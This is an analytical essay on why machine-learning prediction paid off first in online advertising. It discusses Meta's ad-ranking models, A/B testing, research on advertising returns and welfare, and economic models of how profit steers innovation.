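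The platform loses about 5% of its revenue, but the advertisers lose much more. If the bids equal what conversions are worth to the advertisers, A would have gained $5 per thousand impressions after paying for the adverts, whereas B gains only about 71 cents. Users see an advert they are half as likely to click. More accurate predictions can therefore benefit all three groups, and advertisers who get better value have a reason to spend more.

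The contract determines who pays for a mistake. If B had agreed to pay by the impression, the platform would have collected the full $20 and B would have received only $15 worth of conversions. An error that inflated every advert's probability by 40% would do no harm in this simple auction, because the ranking and the price would stay the same. Errors cost money when they favour some adverts over others. When thousands of adverts compete, those whose chances the model has overestimated also tend to rank near the top, because the error makes them more likely to win.

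Even with better predictions, the formula estimates only how likely a conversion is after someone sees the advert, and some of those people would have bought the product anyway. A shop's regular customers, for example, are easy to identify as likely buyers, but an advert may barely change what they do. An advertiser that pays for every recorded conversion can therefore pay for sales the advert did not cause.

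### Meta's shared advertising model

Meta has put considerable effort into estimating these probabilities with its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). Because few advert views lead to a click or purchase, Meta trains GEM on how people respond to ordinary posts as well as adverts. The data include long histories of what each user has viewed and clicked, and details such as the user's age and location and the advert's format. What someone does on Instagram can improve predictions about adverts on Facebook.

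A user who stays longer sees more adverts and leaves more data about which adverts might work. Meta found that a mixture of views, clicks and conversions gave better predictions than a history containing only one kind of action, so even a view that doesn't lead to a click or conversion can have some commercial value.

Meta's GEM model has trillions of parameters in its embedding tables, which hold entries for users and items, and billions more in the rest of the network. It is too slow and expensive to run for every advert on every visit, because the system has to rank thousands of adverts within milliseconds. Meta instead uses GEM to improve hundreds of smaller models, each with a narrower task, such as predicting conversions in one part of an app.

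One method is distillation, in which a small model trains on predictions from the large model, GEM, as well as on what users did. If someone saw a shoe advert and did not click, the raw record contains only a "no". GEM might have put the chance of a click at 4%, which is more informative because it reflects patterns across many similar cases. GEM's predictions can go out of date, so an extra component corrects them with the latest results before the small model trains on them. The small models can also reuse parts of GEM directly.

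In a newer design, which Meta described in August 2026, a large model processes thousands of a user's past actions in advance and stores a summary. When the user opens the app, a faster model combines that summary with their latest actions and the available adverts. This allows Meta to keep enlarging the first model without slowing the feed.

GEM trains on several thousand of the newest graphics processors, the chips that also train large language models. Over twelve months, Meta quadrupled the computation used to train it. Engineers could not simply copy shortcuts that speed up language models, such as low-precision arithmetic, because predictions of clicks and conversions are very sensitive to small numerical changes. This probably matters to Meta because, as in the auction example, modest errors can change which advert wins.

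In November 2025, Meta credited GEM with raising advert conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% in the Facebook feed during the second quarter of that year. In August 2026, it reported that the newer design, "together with our broader model innovations", had cumulatively raised conversions by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, and advert clicks on Facebook by 3.5%.

Meta reported these figures itself and did not explain how it measured them. The August figures combine several improvements, so they do not show what the new design achieved alone. Adding them to the earlier figures could count some gains twice. The figures may also include purchases that people would have made without the adverts.

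Small percentage gains are still worth a lot to a company of Meta's size. At its third-quarter rate, Meta earns about $250 billion a year from advertising, so a 1% increase would bring in $2.5 billion a year. Meta also reports that predictions improve steadily as computation grows, with no sign yet of levelling off. The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of computation yields roughly the same improvement as the last but requires twice as much additional computation. The returns diminish, but predictably enough for managers to budget for them.

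### How live experiments choose the winners

A more accurate model does not always make a better product, so platforms test changes on live users, usually in a randomised trial called an A/B test. A platform might show a random 1% of users a new version of the feed and compare them with another 1% who keep the old one. If clicks or revenue rise and nothing else the company tracks gets noticeably worse, it usually releases the new version to everyone.

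Experiments can measure effects that can't be determined by reading the code. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan pointed out that the effect on reach could be smaller or larger than the two- to fourfold increase many readers assumed, because it depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts to them. Only Twitter could know the actual effect, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

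These tests need a great deal of data. A common rule of thumb for the number of impressions in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the usual rate of clicks or conversions and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many impressions, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect a rise in the click rate from 2% to 2.02%, the company needs about 8 million impressions in each group. Detecting the same 1% relative improvement in a conversion rate of 0.1% takes about 160 million. The rule treats impressions as independent, so real tests need somewhat more. Meta records billions of interactions between users and adverts every day, so it can run many such tests at once.

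Advertising tests can exaggerate the improvement from a new version because an advertiser often has one daily budget that pays for the ads shown to both groups of users. If the new version spends the money faster, less remains for the old version, whose results then get worse. The company can prevent this by giving each group its own share of the budget.

How quickly a company can get results from a measure strongly influences whether it uses that measure. It can record clicks within seconds and many purchases within days, but it has to wait a year to learn whether new users stay that long. In that time, a team could run 26 two-week tests in sequence. By the end of a year-long test, the product would have changed so much that the result might no longer apply. Any single change also usually has only a small effect on whether people stay, which is hard to separate from the other reasons they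 leave.

A change that raises clicks this week but drives away a few users next year will therefore tend to pass. Extra adverts can have this effect, because the revenue arrives at once while annoyance builds slowly. Managers may care about the long term and still approve such changes, because their evidence covers only two weeks. The models have a similar bias, because they can learn only from outcomes the company has already recorded.

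Companies can reduce the problem by keeping a small group of users on an old version for many months, although those users miss any real improvements. They can also look for early signs that predicted long-term use in past experiments. But a sign may stop predicting long-term use once the company optimises for it. For example, even if people who follow many accounts tend to stay, pushing everyone to follow more may not make them stay.

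X's August code contains a tool for withholding posts in experiments. It assigns each combination of a post and a viewer to one of a hundred groups, and X can hide the posts in some groups. Each viewer would miss some posts and see others, so the tool is better suited to measuring the effect of individual posts than to testing whether a different feed would keep people on X longer. By default, it withholds no posts.

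## Why advertising pays sooner than other uses

Advertising has the features that tend to make prediction profitable quickly. The same decision comes up many times, the outcome arrives within minutes or days, and mistakes do little harm. Software can act on the prediction automatically, and nobody has to approve the system beforehand. Each extra user costs little, and the system's owner keeps the gain. The prediction methods alone don't explain why advertising became profitable first, because the same methods can also predict disease.

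A hospital screening tool has few of them. In a hypothetical example, a hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, mostly to look for pneumonia, broken ribs and similar problems. A company offers it software that checks every image for early lung cancer, which about 150 of the patients have.

### Learning from outcomes

Meta records billions of interactions with adverts every day and can train its next model on them almost at once. The hospital adds 150 cancers a year to the screening company's data, and the company learns about them slowly because a patient whose X-ray looks suspicious may wait weeks for a scan and a biopsy. If the software misses a tumour, the patient may seem healthy for years and then go to a different hospital, so the company may never hear of the mistake.

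Finding out whether the tool saves lives takes even longer. Suppose 30% of the patients with cancer are alive five years after the X-ray, and the company hopes to raise this to 35%. Each group then needs about 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² = 1,344 patients with cancer, by the rule of thumb for A/B tests given earlier. The hospital would need almost 18 years to enrol both groups and another five to see the result. Twenty such hospitals could enrol enough patients in a year, but they would have to agree on a procedure and share their records, and they would still have to wait five years for the result.

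### Acting on a prediction

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, put the typical price of showing one online advert at under two cents. If a platform wrongly predicts that a user will respond to an advert, the user usually scrolls past and the loss is less than two cents. The platform can therefore afford to show some adverts just to learn how people respond. Some mistakes, such as showing an advert for a scam, cost users far more, but the platform doesn't bear most of that cost.

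At the hospital, a missed tumour can kill a patient, while a false alarm sends a healthy person for scans and perhaps a biopsy. If the software wrongly flags only 2% of the healthy patients, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a year. Even if it finds all 150 cancers, 87% of the people it flags are healthy.

When an advertising model selects an advert, software displays it within milliseconds. A hospital's prediction from a medical image doesn't help the patient until a radiologist checks the image, someone contacts the patient and a scanner becomes free. If the scanner is fully booked, a better prediction only changes the order in which patients are scanned.

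Meta also doesn't need a regulator's permission before it releases a new advertising model, although privacy and consumer law still apply. In most rich countries, software that helps to diagnose cancer counts as a medical device, so its maker usually needs clearance before selling it. Each hospital then runs its own checks. Much of this delay is worthwhile because mistakes can harm patients, but it still postpones the first payment.

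### Spreading the cost and keeping the gain

An average of 3.60 billion people used Meta's apps each day in June 2026. Serving each of them takes some computing power, but Meta can spread the cost of developing a model across all of them and doesn't have to install anything for a new user. The screening company has to connect its software to each hospital's scanners and records, train the staff and check that the model works on that hospital's patients.

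The advertiser pays the platform that made the prediction, so the platform keeps much of the gain. If a medical screening tool saves a life, most of the benefit goes to the patient and their family. An insurer may save money on late-stage treatment, and a hospital that charges for each treatment may lose income. The company that makes the tool earns only what the hospital will pay, which may have little to do with the value of the lives saved.

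Even small improvements are worth paying for when a company sells enough advertising. If revenue rose in proportion to conversions, a 1% gain in conversions would bring Meta about $630 million more a quarter. The same gain would bring a website with $1 million of quarterly advertising revenue only $10,000 more, which would not pay for one engineer.

Meta has reported gains at least this large. In the last quarter of 2025, it doubled the cluster of processors that trains its GEM model and adopted a new design, which raised conversions on Instagram by more than 1%, according to PPC Land (2026). PPC Land also reports that Meta's finance chief credited several model changes with a 15.7% rise in Facebook conversions in the second quarter of 2026.

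Revenue may not rise in proportion, however, because an advertiser with a fixed budget may get more conversions for the same money. Other advertisers spend more when their adverts work better. Meta said that businesses using its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion, and increased their spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that did not use them (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026). Businesses that were already growing may have been more likely to use the assistant, so its advice may not explain the whole difference.

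Fraud detection, another early use of machine learning, shares most of these features. Banks and card companies make a decision on every payment, software can block a suspicious one at once, customers soon report the frauds it misses, and the companies keep much of the money saved. This suggests that the features matter more than anything peculiar to advertising.

### Why platforms sell attention instead of subscriptions

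A platform with billions of users could charge them directly, but most platforms don't. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) investigates why. It treats adverts as a price that users pay in attention, and tests how strongly users react to it.

In the experiment, 1,810 Facebook users in the United States installed a Chrome extension on their computers. For six weeks the extension only recorded what they saw and did. It then hid most adverts from one randomly chosen group. For another group it replaced many adverts with ones Facebook had picked for other people, which made the targeting worse without changing the number of adverts. Each group had its own control group. In the control group for the replacements, the extension replaced each advert with itself, so that any delay it caused would affect both groups equally.

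Hiding adverts cut their share of what people saw by 82%, but active time on Facebook rose by only 6%, or about 40 seconds a day. The increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though it was in versions that reduced the influence of a few extremely heavy users. Dividing the 6% rise by the 82% cut gives an elasticity of about −0.07, so 10% more adverts would reduce active time by less than 1%.

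Untargeted adverts had no clear effect on active time in the first six weeks, but reduced it by 13% over about 19 weeks. This reduction is uncertain because it loses statistical significance under a more cautious method that allows for similarities between one person's days, although it is significant under that method when the analysis also shrinks extreme values. If the effect is real, better predictions earn a platform more money in two ways, since people click on more adverts and stay longer.

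In the researchers' model, showing more adverts lowers the price advertisers pay for each one, which is one reason a platform can choose to limit them. Platforms also seem to vary the number of adverts from person to person. Adverts made up 12.8% of the average participant's Facebook feed, and lasting differences between people accounted for 67% of the variation. Participants whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to adverts saw fewer of them. A platform can thus take up more of some people's attention than others' without announcing it, whereas it would be harder to charge people different monthly fees unannounced.

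Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then simulated a Facebook that had no adverts and charged everyone the same subscription. Profits were slightly higher with adverts, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The subscription earned more from each person who stayed, but fewer people stayed, and each departure made Facebook less useful to everyone else. Users as a group were better off with adverts. When the simulated platform let users choose, about 17% paid to avoid adverts, and profits hardly changed.

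The simulation holds content quality constant. A company that needed subscription renewals rather than extra minutes of use might rank posts differently, and people might pay more for the result. The simulation leaves out this possibility, so it doesn't show that users are better off with the kind of feed that advertising encourages.

The simulation also relies on an assumption about how much people would pay to use Facebook. The researchers had asked participants how much money they would want in return for giving it up for four weeks. People usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the simulation multiplied each answer by 0.05, a ratio from an earlier study. It therefore assumed that someone who asked for $40 would pay only $2 to keep using Facebook. The finding that users resist monetary prices depends partly on this ratio, and a higher one would make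 subscriptions look more profitable.

Subscription companies have also moved towards advertising. In 2015 Reed Hastings of Netflix wrote, "No advertising coming onto Netflix. Period." Netflix introduced adverts in 2022, and they brought in $1.45 billion in 2024. The marketing researchers Proserpio and Wilbur cite this case to argue that successful platforms tend to end up selling adverts, whatever their founders intended. As a platform offers more choices, people find it harder to search, and sellers become willing to pay for a prominent place.

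### Nine years without adverts

A much larger experiment avoids some weaknesses of the browser study, which covered only desktop computers and people who had responded to a recruitment advert. Since 2013, Facebook has shown no feed adverts to a random 0.5% of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025) surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw adverts as usual. They offered each person a random sum between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month, and later made the payment available to a small random sample of those who accepted.

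The median user who saw no adverts wanted $31.95 to leave Facebook, and the median user who saw them wanted $31.04, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who saw adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so adverts affect behaviour, but the survey showed no clear sign that they make Facebook less valuable to its users. The effects of annoying and useful adverts may cancel out, or both may be small.

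The experiment can't rule out that adverts reduce the median value users place on Facebook by as much as $3.06 a month. That is nearly as much as Facebook's revenue at the time, which was $3.18 a month per user worldwide. In the United States and Canada, monthly revenue per user was $16.10, about five times the largest plausible reduction.

Four of the paper's seven authors worked for Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The experiment also removes adverts from one person at a time while adverts shown to everyone else still fund the service. It can't show what would happen if Facebook dropped advertising altogether, because posts, the products on sale and their prices might all change.

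### Do advertisers know what they are buying?

Advertisers care about sales that would not have happened without the advert, but these are much harder to count than clicks or recorded conversions. Lewis and Rao, who had worked at Yahoo, analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and financial firms to find out how hard these sales are to measure.

Their typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. If half of each sale is profit, the campaign needs to add 35 cents of sales per person to earn a 25% return, because 17.5 cents is 25% more than 14. People spent an average of $7 with the retailer during the period. But most bought nothing and a few bought a lot, so the standard deviation, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people, was $75. The strength of the evidence from a randomised trial is then:

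t = √(n ÷ 2) × (0.35 ÷ 75)

Here n is the number of people in each group, and researchers usually want t to be about 2 or more. With a million people in each group, t is 3.3, which is fairly strong evidence that the adverts had an effect. With 100,000, t is only 1.04, so a very profitable campaign would usually look no different from a useless one.

Showing that the adverts made a profit is harder still. The campaign breaks even at 28 cents of extra sales, so the trial has to distinguish 35 cents from 28. That 7-cent difference is a fifth of the full 35 cents, so equally strong evidence takes 25 times as many people, or 25 million in each group. In the 25 real experiments, the median confidence interval for the return (the range of values compatible with the data) was more than 100 percentage points wide, according to the published version of Lewis and Rao's paper, *The Unfavorable Economics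 of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015). An advertiser with an estimated return of 20% might therefore be losing 30% or making 70%.

Comparing people who happened to see an advert with people who didn't is cheaper but can be badly misleading. Suppose an advert costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30. It breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the platform shows it to people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, that difference is 600 times the break-even effect the advertiser wants to measure.

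eBay found out how much this can matter. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran large experiments on the adverts that the company bought beside search results. Adverts on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because people who typed "eBay" were going there anyway. On other searches, the adverts did attract new and infrequent customers. However, most of the money went on frequent customers whom the adverts didn't influence, so the average return was negative. Estimates made without experiments had put the returns several times too high or worse.

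These results apply most directly to well-known companies. Lewis and Rao warn that theirs may not hold for small firms or new products. A new shop with almost no customers has few sales that would have happened anyway, so it can more easily tell how many sales an advert adds.

### Can spending persist without proven returns?

Overspending on advertising can probably persist, because a company that can't measure its returns can't easily learn that it is spending too much. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising. If returns were easy to see, competition would push those firms towards similar budgets. Proserpio and Wilbur add that advertising managers, whether in-house or at an agency, may have different interests from the company paying for the adverts. A manager whose budget depends on adverts working has little reason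 to order a trial that might show they don't.

Advertisers can also keep spending when each measures its return perfectly. Suppose two shoe shops share a town's customers. Either can spend $10,000 on adverts and take $15,000 of profit from a rival that doesn't advertise. If both advertise, they split the customers as before and each is $10,000 worse off. A shop that stopped alone would save $10,000 and lose $15,000, so if it tested stopping, it would find that advertising pays. Proserpio and Wilbur suggest that some advertising works like this, with the platform gaining at the advertisers' expense.

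Even so, advertising does work for some firms. AdExchanger describes a University of Chicago study of television advertising by 288 brands, in which at least 11.2% had a clearly positive long-term return. More than two-thirds had a positive estimate at some point, though many of those estimates were too uncertain to rely on. Nils Wernerfelt, a former Meta employee who co-wrote the nine-year Facebook study, told the writer Pavlus that when digital advertising becomes less effective, "firms go out of business and prices go up for consumers". If so, many firms do benefit from advertising, even if they can't measure exactly how much.

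An advertising platform gets paid while advertisers are still trying to find out whether the adverts work. A company with a cancer-screening tool may have to provide evidence before its first sale, and hospitals may want more before they buy. Advertising may therefore pay sooner partly because it faces a lower standard of proof, rather than because its benefits are better measured.

Platforms are now selling better measurement as a product. Meta's "incremental attribution" tries to aim adverts at conversions that would not have happened otherwise. Meta's *2026* (2026), a post about its advertising business, reports that the latest version produced 24% more of these conversions than the company's standard method. Within seven months of launch, the product was bringing in billions of dollars a year. Its popularity suggests that many advertisers doubt the standard figures, but they still depend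 on the company selling the adverts to measure their effect.

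## When profit steers innovation in the wrong direction

Advertising may have been the first big market for machine learning simply because it was an easier business than medicine. Society lost out if profits drew people and money away from more valuable uses, but not merely because advertising came first. Economists have modeled when such diversion happens. Their models don't settle whether it happened with advertising, but they show which facts the answer depends on.

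### Two technologies and a fixed number of scientists

Acemoglu's model has two technologies, which can partly replace each other, and a fixed number of scientists. Each scientist works on whichever technology will earn them more. Inventors sell what they invent for more than it costs to produce, and they ignore any harm or benefit to people outside the sale. Acemoglu then imagines a planner who can move scientists between the technologies but can't change any prices, and compares the planner's mix with the market's:

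socially best ratio ÷ market ratio = [(μ2/μ1)^−1 × (1 + μ2)/(1 + μ1) × (1 − τ2)/(1 − τ1)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Each ratio is the amount of technology 2 divided by the amount of technology 1. A result of 1 means the market produces the right mix, and a result below 1 means it produces too much of technology 2.

The markup, μ, is the proportion by which a price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. The price-adjusted external harm, τ, is the harm an improvement does to outsiders per dollar of output it adds. If τ is 0.1, an improvement that adds a dollar of output also does ten cents of uncompensated harm. A negative τ means the improvement benefits outsiders.

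The exponent depends on σ, which measures how easily the economy can substitute one technology for the other, and on δ, the degree of path dependence, or how much past progress in a field makes further progress there easier. The formula holds only if δσ is less than 1. Above 1, a lead is such an advantage that all the scientists end up working on one technology.

Suppose that technology 2 targets adverts and technology 1 detects disease. The advertising software has a markup of 40% and does ten cents of external harm per dollar of output, so μ2 = 0.4 and τ2 = 0.1. The medical software has a markup of 10% and brings outsiders 20 cents of benefit per dollar, so μ1 = 0.1 and τ1 = −0.2. These numbers are invented. They give:

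(0.4/0.1)^−1 × (1.4/1.1) × (0.9/1.2) = 0.25 × 1.27 × 0.75 ≈ 0.24

If the exponent is 1, the best ratio of advertising technology to medical technology is 24% of the market's ratio. For example, a market that produced four times as much advertising technology as medical technology should have produced roughly equal amounts. If the exponent is 2, as it is when σ is 1 and δ is 0.5, the best ratio falls to 6% of the market's.

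Most of the distortion in this example comes from the markups. With a 40% markup, about 29 cents of every dollar of sales is profit, compared with nine cents for a 10% markup. That difference alone would lower the answer to 0.32, while the external harm and benefit alone would lower it only to 0.75. So firms seeking profit can favour the wrong technology even when neither technology harms anyone.

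The model fits advertising and medicine less well because they are poor substitutes for each other, so σ would probably be low. If σ were 0.5 and δ were zero, the best ratio would be about half the market's, which is still a large gap but much smaller than the gap implied by 0.06.

### Estimates for automation, health care and energy

Acemoglu estimated the distortion in three fields, none of which is advertising. The ranges in the table come from using data at five-year and ten-year intervals.

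| | Automation | Health care | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology the market overproduces | Machines that replace workers | Cures for late-stage disease | Fossil fuels |
| Alternative | Tools that make workers more productive | Prevention | Clean energy |
| Main cause | External harm of 0.07 | Markups of 170% and 46% | External harm of 0.13 |
| Best ratio ÷ market ratio | 0.79–0.82 | 0.43–0.45 | 0.44–0.57 |
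| Estimated loss of welfare | About 1% | 5–6% of health care consumption | 2–3% |

Automation does harm because many workers earn more than they could elsewhere. When a machine replaces such a worker, the firm saves the whole wage, but the worker loses the extra pay. Acemoglu puts that extra pay at 15% of earnings, based on how far wages fall after people lose their jobs. If it were half that, the best ratio would be about 0.9 times the market's.

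In health care, insurance lets companies charge high prices to people who are already ill. In 2011 Bristol-Myers Squibb priced its melanoma drug Yervoy at $120,000 for four doses, which extended life by about four months. Acemoglu also compared treatment and prevention technologies by the years of healthy life each produces per dollar, ignoring markups. Prevention produced about 60% more, and the best ratio of treatment to prevention was just under 0.6 times the market's.

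In energy, with five-year data, an external harm of 0.13 reduces the ratio to 0.44. The ratio would fall only to 0.87 if the exponent were 1, but the exponent is nearly 6 because clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes and past work in each makes further work easier. That harm includes only climate damage within the United States. When Acemoglu included damage to the rest of the world, the best policy was to stop nearly all research on fossil-fuel technology.

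Acemoglu asks readers to treat these numbers with "ample caution", mainly because markups and external harms are hard to measure. Some alternative versions of the automation estimate put the ratio as low as 0.34.

The assumption that research follows profit has better evidence. In earlier work that Acemoglu reviews, a 1% larger market for a type of drug was associated with 4% more new drugs of that type. After US policy changes enlarged the market for certain vaccines, clinical trials of those vaccines became 2.5 times as likely. Medical research responds to the diseases of rich countries but not of poor ones. Plant breeders likewise concentrate on pests that matter in the United States and other Western countries. According to one estimate, better targeting towards conditions in poorer countries could raise world agricultural output by about 58%.

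An estimate for advertising would first require its markup. This is probably high because showing one more advert costs a platform very little, but running medical software on one more image is also cheap. The bigger difference may be in τ, because what patients gain from early detection, beyond what the hospital pays for the software, counts as an external benefit. The external effect of better advertising could be positive or negative, since it includes free services as well as the effects of feeds on politics and wellbeing.

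### When some people trust adverts too much

One possible harm comes from the adverts themselves. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that can show adverts, charge a subscription or do both. A company advertises a product that suits only some users, and the adverts contain real information about whether it suits them. Sophisticated users know how often an advert makes an unsuitable product look good, but naive users underestimate this, perhaps because they don't realise how closely the platform has matched the advert to them.

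For example, suppose a product suits half of users. The advert appeals to 60% of the users the product suits and 40% of those it doesn't. Sophisticated users raise their estimate that the product will suit them from 50% to 60% if the advert appeals to them, and lower it to 40% if it doesn't. These changes cancel out, so their average estimate stays at 50%. Naive users think the advert would appeal to only 20% of the users the product doesn't suit. They raise their estimate to 75% if the advert appeals to them and lower it to 33% if it doesn't, so their average estimate rises to 54%.

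The advert therefore gives sophisticated users useful information without increasing their total purchases, while naive users buy more on average. Suppose a unit costs $10 to make, and each person buys 100 units times their estimate, minus one unit per dollar of the price. Without adverts, the most profitable price is $30. If half the users are naive and see the advert, the price rises to about $31, and sophisticated users pay the extra dollar too, although the advert never misled them.

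These numbers are invented, but the full model works the same way. The advertiser's extra profit comes from naive users, and the platform takes that profit as its fee, so it adds adverts until naive users are only just willing to stay. Sophisticated users leave or, if the platform offers a subscription, pay a price equal to what the content is worth to them. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist.

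This happens only when adverts make unsuitable products look good often enough. In this model, the platform chooses advertising above that threshold. Below it, the platform earns more from subscriptions, and users are no worse off than they would be without the platform. A larger share of sophisticated users makes advertising less attractive to the platform, which partly protects naive users. If the platform can also choose how misleading the adverts are, it makes them as misleading as it can.

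Competition does not remove the problem. Two companies with identical products would normally undercut each other until the price fell to the cost of production. Adverts lead some people to prefer one brand and some the other, so both companies can charge more.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Naive users must be too optimistic after seeing adverts. If they were too suspicious, neither the platform nor the advertiser would gain from misleading them.
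- Each person's purchases rise in a straight line with their estimate of the product. This is why adverts shown to sophisticated users earn nothing in the model. With other patterns of demand they could earn something.
- Everyone pays the same price. If the seller could tell the groups apart perfectly, naive users would pay more and sophisticated users would no longer pay for their mistakes.
- A single platform can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it keeps all the value of its entertainment. With competing platforms the finding is weaker, namely that users are worse off than they would be if nobody misread adverts.

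In *Comment*, a response to a 2024 version of the paper, Tucker asked why repeating an advert should give people more information and why sophisticated users would pay to avoid useful adverts. The 2025 version answers both questions. Repeating an advert adds no information, but showing adverts more often makes a user more likely to see one at all. Sophisticated users would pay to avoid adverts because adverts take time away from entertainment, and these users value the information in adverts less than naive users do. Tucker's doubt about whether the model fits social media is harder to answer. Users of a social network make content for one another and benefit when more people join, whereas the model's platform is more like a streaming service.

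Acemoglu and colleagues add that the model fits search less well, because people who search mainly care about their query. It therefore explains little about a large part of Google's business. They also do not estimate how many people are naive, so the model shows how advertising could harm people but not how much it does. The model's assumption that a platform leaves users with nothing fits poorly with the Facebook surveys in the previous section, in which people wanted considerable sums to leave.

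Even so, the model is a useful exception to the auction example, where better predictions benefited users, advertisers and the platform. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue more generally in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that accurate predictions about people do not automatically improve their outcomes. A platform that gets better at predicting who will buy may partly be getting better at finding people who will misjudge the advert.

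### Crowding into the same problems

Research can go in the wrong direction even if nobody is naive and inventors earn exactly what their inventions are worth to society. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that competing researchers crowd into "hot" areas, meaning those with a high expected return for each researcher.

Suppose two researchers can choose between a problem worth $100 million and one worth $40 million. One researcher alone has a 50% chance of solving either problem. If two work separately on the same problem, the chance that at least one of them will solve it is only 60%, because they duplicate much of each other's work. The expected value is $50 million + $20 million = $70 million if they split up, but $60 million if both take the bigger problem.

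Each researcher nonetheless prefers the bigger problem. Someone who joins a rival there has half the chance of winning and expects $30 million, compared with $20 million on the smaller problem. But joining adds only $10 million to the total, because the other $20 million comes out of the rival's expected winnings.

Competition also causes losses over time because it pushes researchers to solve the best problems too early. An important problem left unsolved this year can still be solved next year, so a smaller group could often work on it without much loss to society. But a company that waits may lose the reward to a competitor. Each time someone solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to switch to a new one and learn about it.

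The size of the loss varies greatly with the assumptions. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's calculation, the best allocation is at most about 20% more valuable than the market's when researchers can't move to a new problem. When they can move at a cost of $1 million, a rough calculation based on estimated patent values suggests that the market's allocation yields only 28% of the best possible value. There would be no loss if extra researchers didn't duplicate each other's work and could switch freely.

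Patents do not prevent this crowding, because they give people rights over solutions, and the crowding happens before a problem is solved. Prizes can make it worse if they all go to the same few famous breakthroughs.

Advertising prediction looks like a plausible case of the crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe, though they do not study machine learning. Several large companies employ teams to predict clicks, mostly in secret, so they probably rediscover many of the same techniques. The same could be true of companies that train similar language models, or of academics who all work on the same medical images. Crowding is therefore a reason to expect too much effort in any profitable or prestigious area, not only in advertising.

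### What free services are worth

The best defense of engagement advertising is that it pays for search, email, maps and video that people use for free. A student in Lagos gets much the same search engine as a banker in New York. National income figures mostly leave out this value because users don't pay for the services.

*Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) tried to measure how much people value online services by asking Americans how much money they would want for giving one up. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month, and some participants had to leave Facebook to receive the money. In separate surveys without real payments, the median amounts for a year were $17,530 for all search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for online maps. The median in the nine-year Facebook study was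 lower, at about $31 a month, but still roughly ten times what Facebook earned from the average user.

If these answers are approximately right, advertising-funded companies capture only a small part of the value they create. In Acemoglu's formula, the rest would be a large external benefit, and τ2 would be negative. In the invented example above, an external benefit of about $2.80 per dollar of output would cancel the entire distortion, including the part caused by markups. If the benefit were larger, the market would be putting too little effort into the advertising technology.

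The figures may overstate what these services are worth. Like the answers behind the subscription simulation, they probably far exceed what people would pay, and many Americans could not pay $17,530 for anything. A person who puts a price on leaving Facebook also assumes that their friends will stay. Some people may use Facebook only because everyone else does, and might be glad if everybody left together.

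But even if the figures are right, they measure the value of having a service at all, whereas where to put more effort depends on what the next dollar adds. People had good search engines and email long before Meta trained a model with trillions of parameters to choose adverts. If Meta spent a little less on that model next year, Facebook would still exist, and its users would only see slightly worse adverts. The nine-year study found no clear sign that removing all adverts changes how much people value Facebook.

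The next dollar spent on the service itself could be worth much more than one spent on predicting clicks. A search company that makes its results more accurate benefits billions of people and earns back only part of the value. So the surveys are fairly strong evidence that the advertising-funded internet is not all waste, and they suggest that search and maps may deserve more investment, but they are weak evidence for spending more on click prediction.

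### Small businesses that need targeted adverts

Better targeting also helps companies that could never have afforded a television campaign. Imagine a workshop that makes scissors for left-handed people and earns $20 on each pair before advertising costs. An advert costs one cent to show. If one viewer in 10,000 buys, each sale costs $100 in advertising and the workshop can't survive. If the platform finds people ten times as likely to buy, each sale costs $10 and the business works. Customers also gain, since they might not otherwise have known such scissors existed.

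This benefit is larger for new and specialised businesses than for a company as well known as eBay. It also makes the economy more competitive, because an unknown company with a good product can take customers from a famous one.

The next improvement in targeting does much less. If a new model raises conversions by 1%, the workshop's advertising cost per sale falls from $10 to about $9.90. Rivals will have the same model, so they may bid more for each advert and hand much of the saving to the platform. When an advert wins a customer who would otherwise have bought equally good scissors elsewhere, the workshop is only taking a sale from another shop. A further 1% can still add up to a lot across millions of businesses, and unless customers themselves gain little, the total that platforms report may be less than what society gains from those conversions.

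### Research that advertising profits funded

Advertising profits have also paid for research that has nothing to do with adverts, such as the transformer. Hospitals and universities can build machine learning models with TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software released by Google and Facebook. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and supported it through years when its research earned little. DeepMind later built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and made its predictions free to scientists.

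It is hard to see who else would have paid for all of this at the time. Government grants are usually too small and too short for a project that needs many engineers and a lot of computing. A company with large, steady profits can wait years for results and absorb the losses if a project fails. The benefits spread well beyond the company, as they do with other research. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that the social return to innovation is about twice the private return. The ratio could well be higher for free software and published science.

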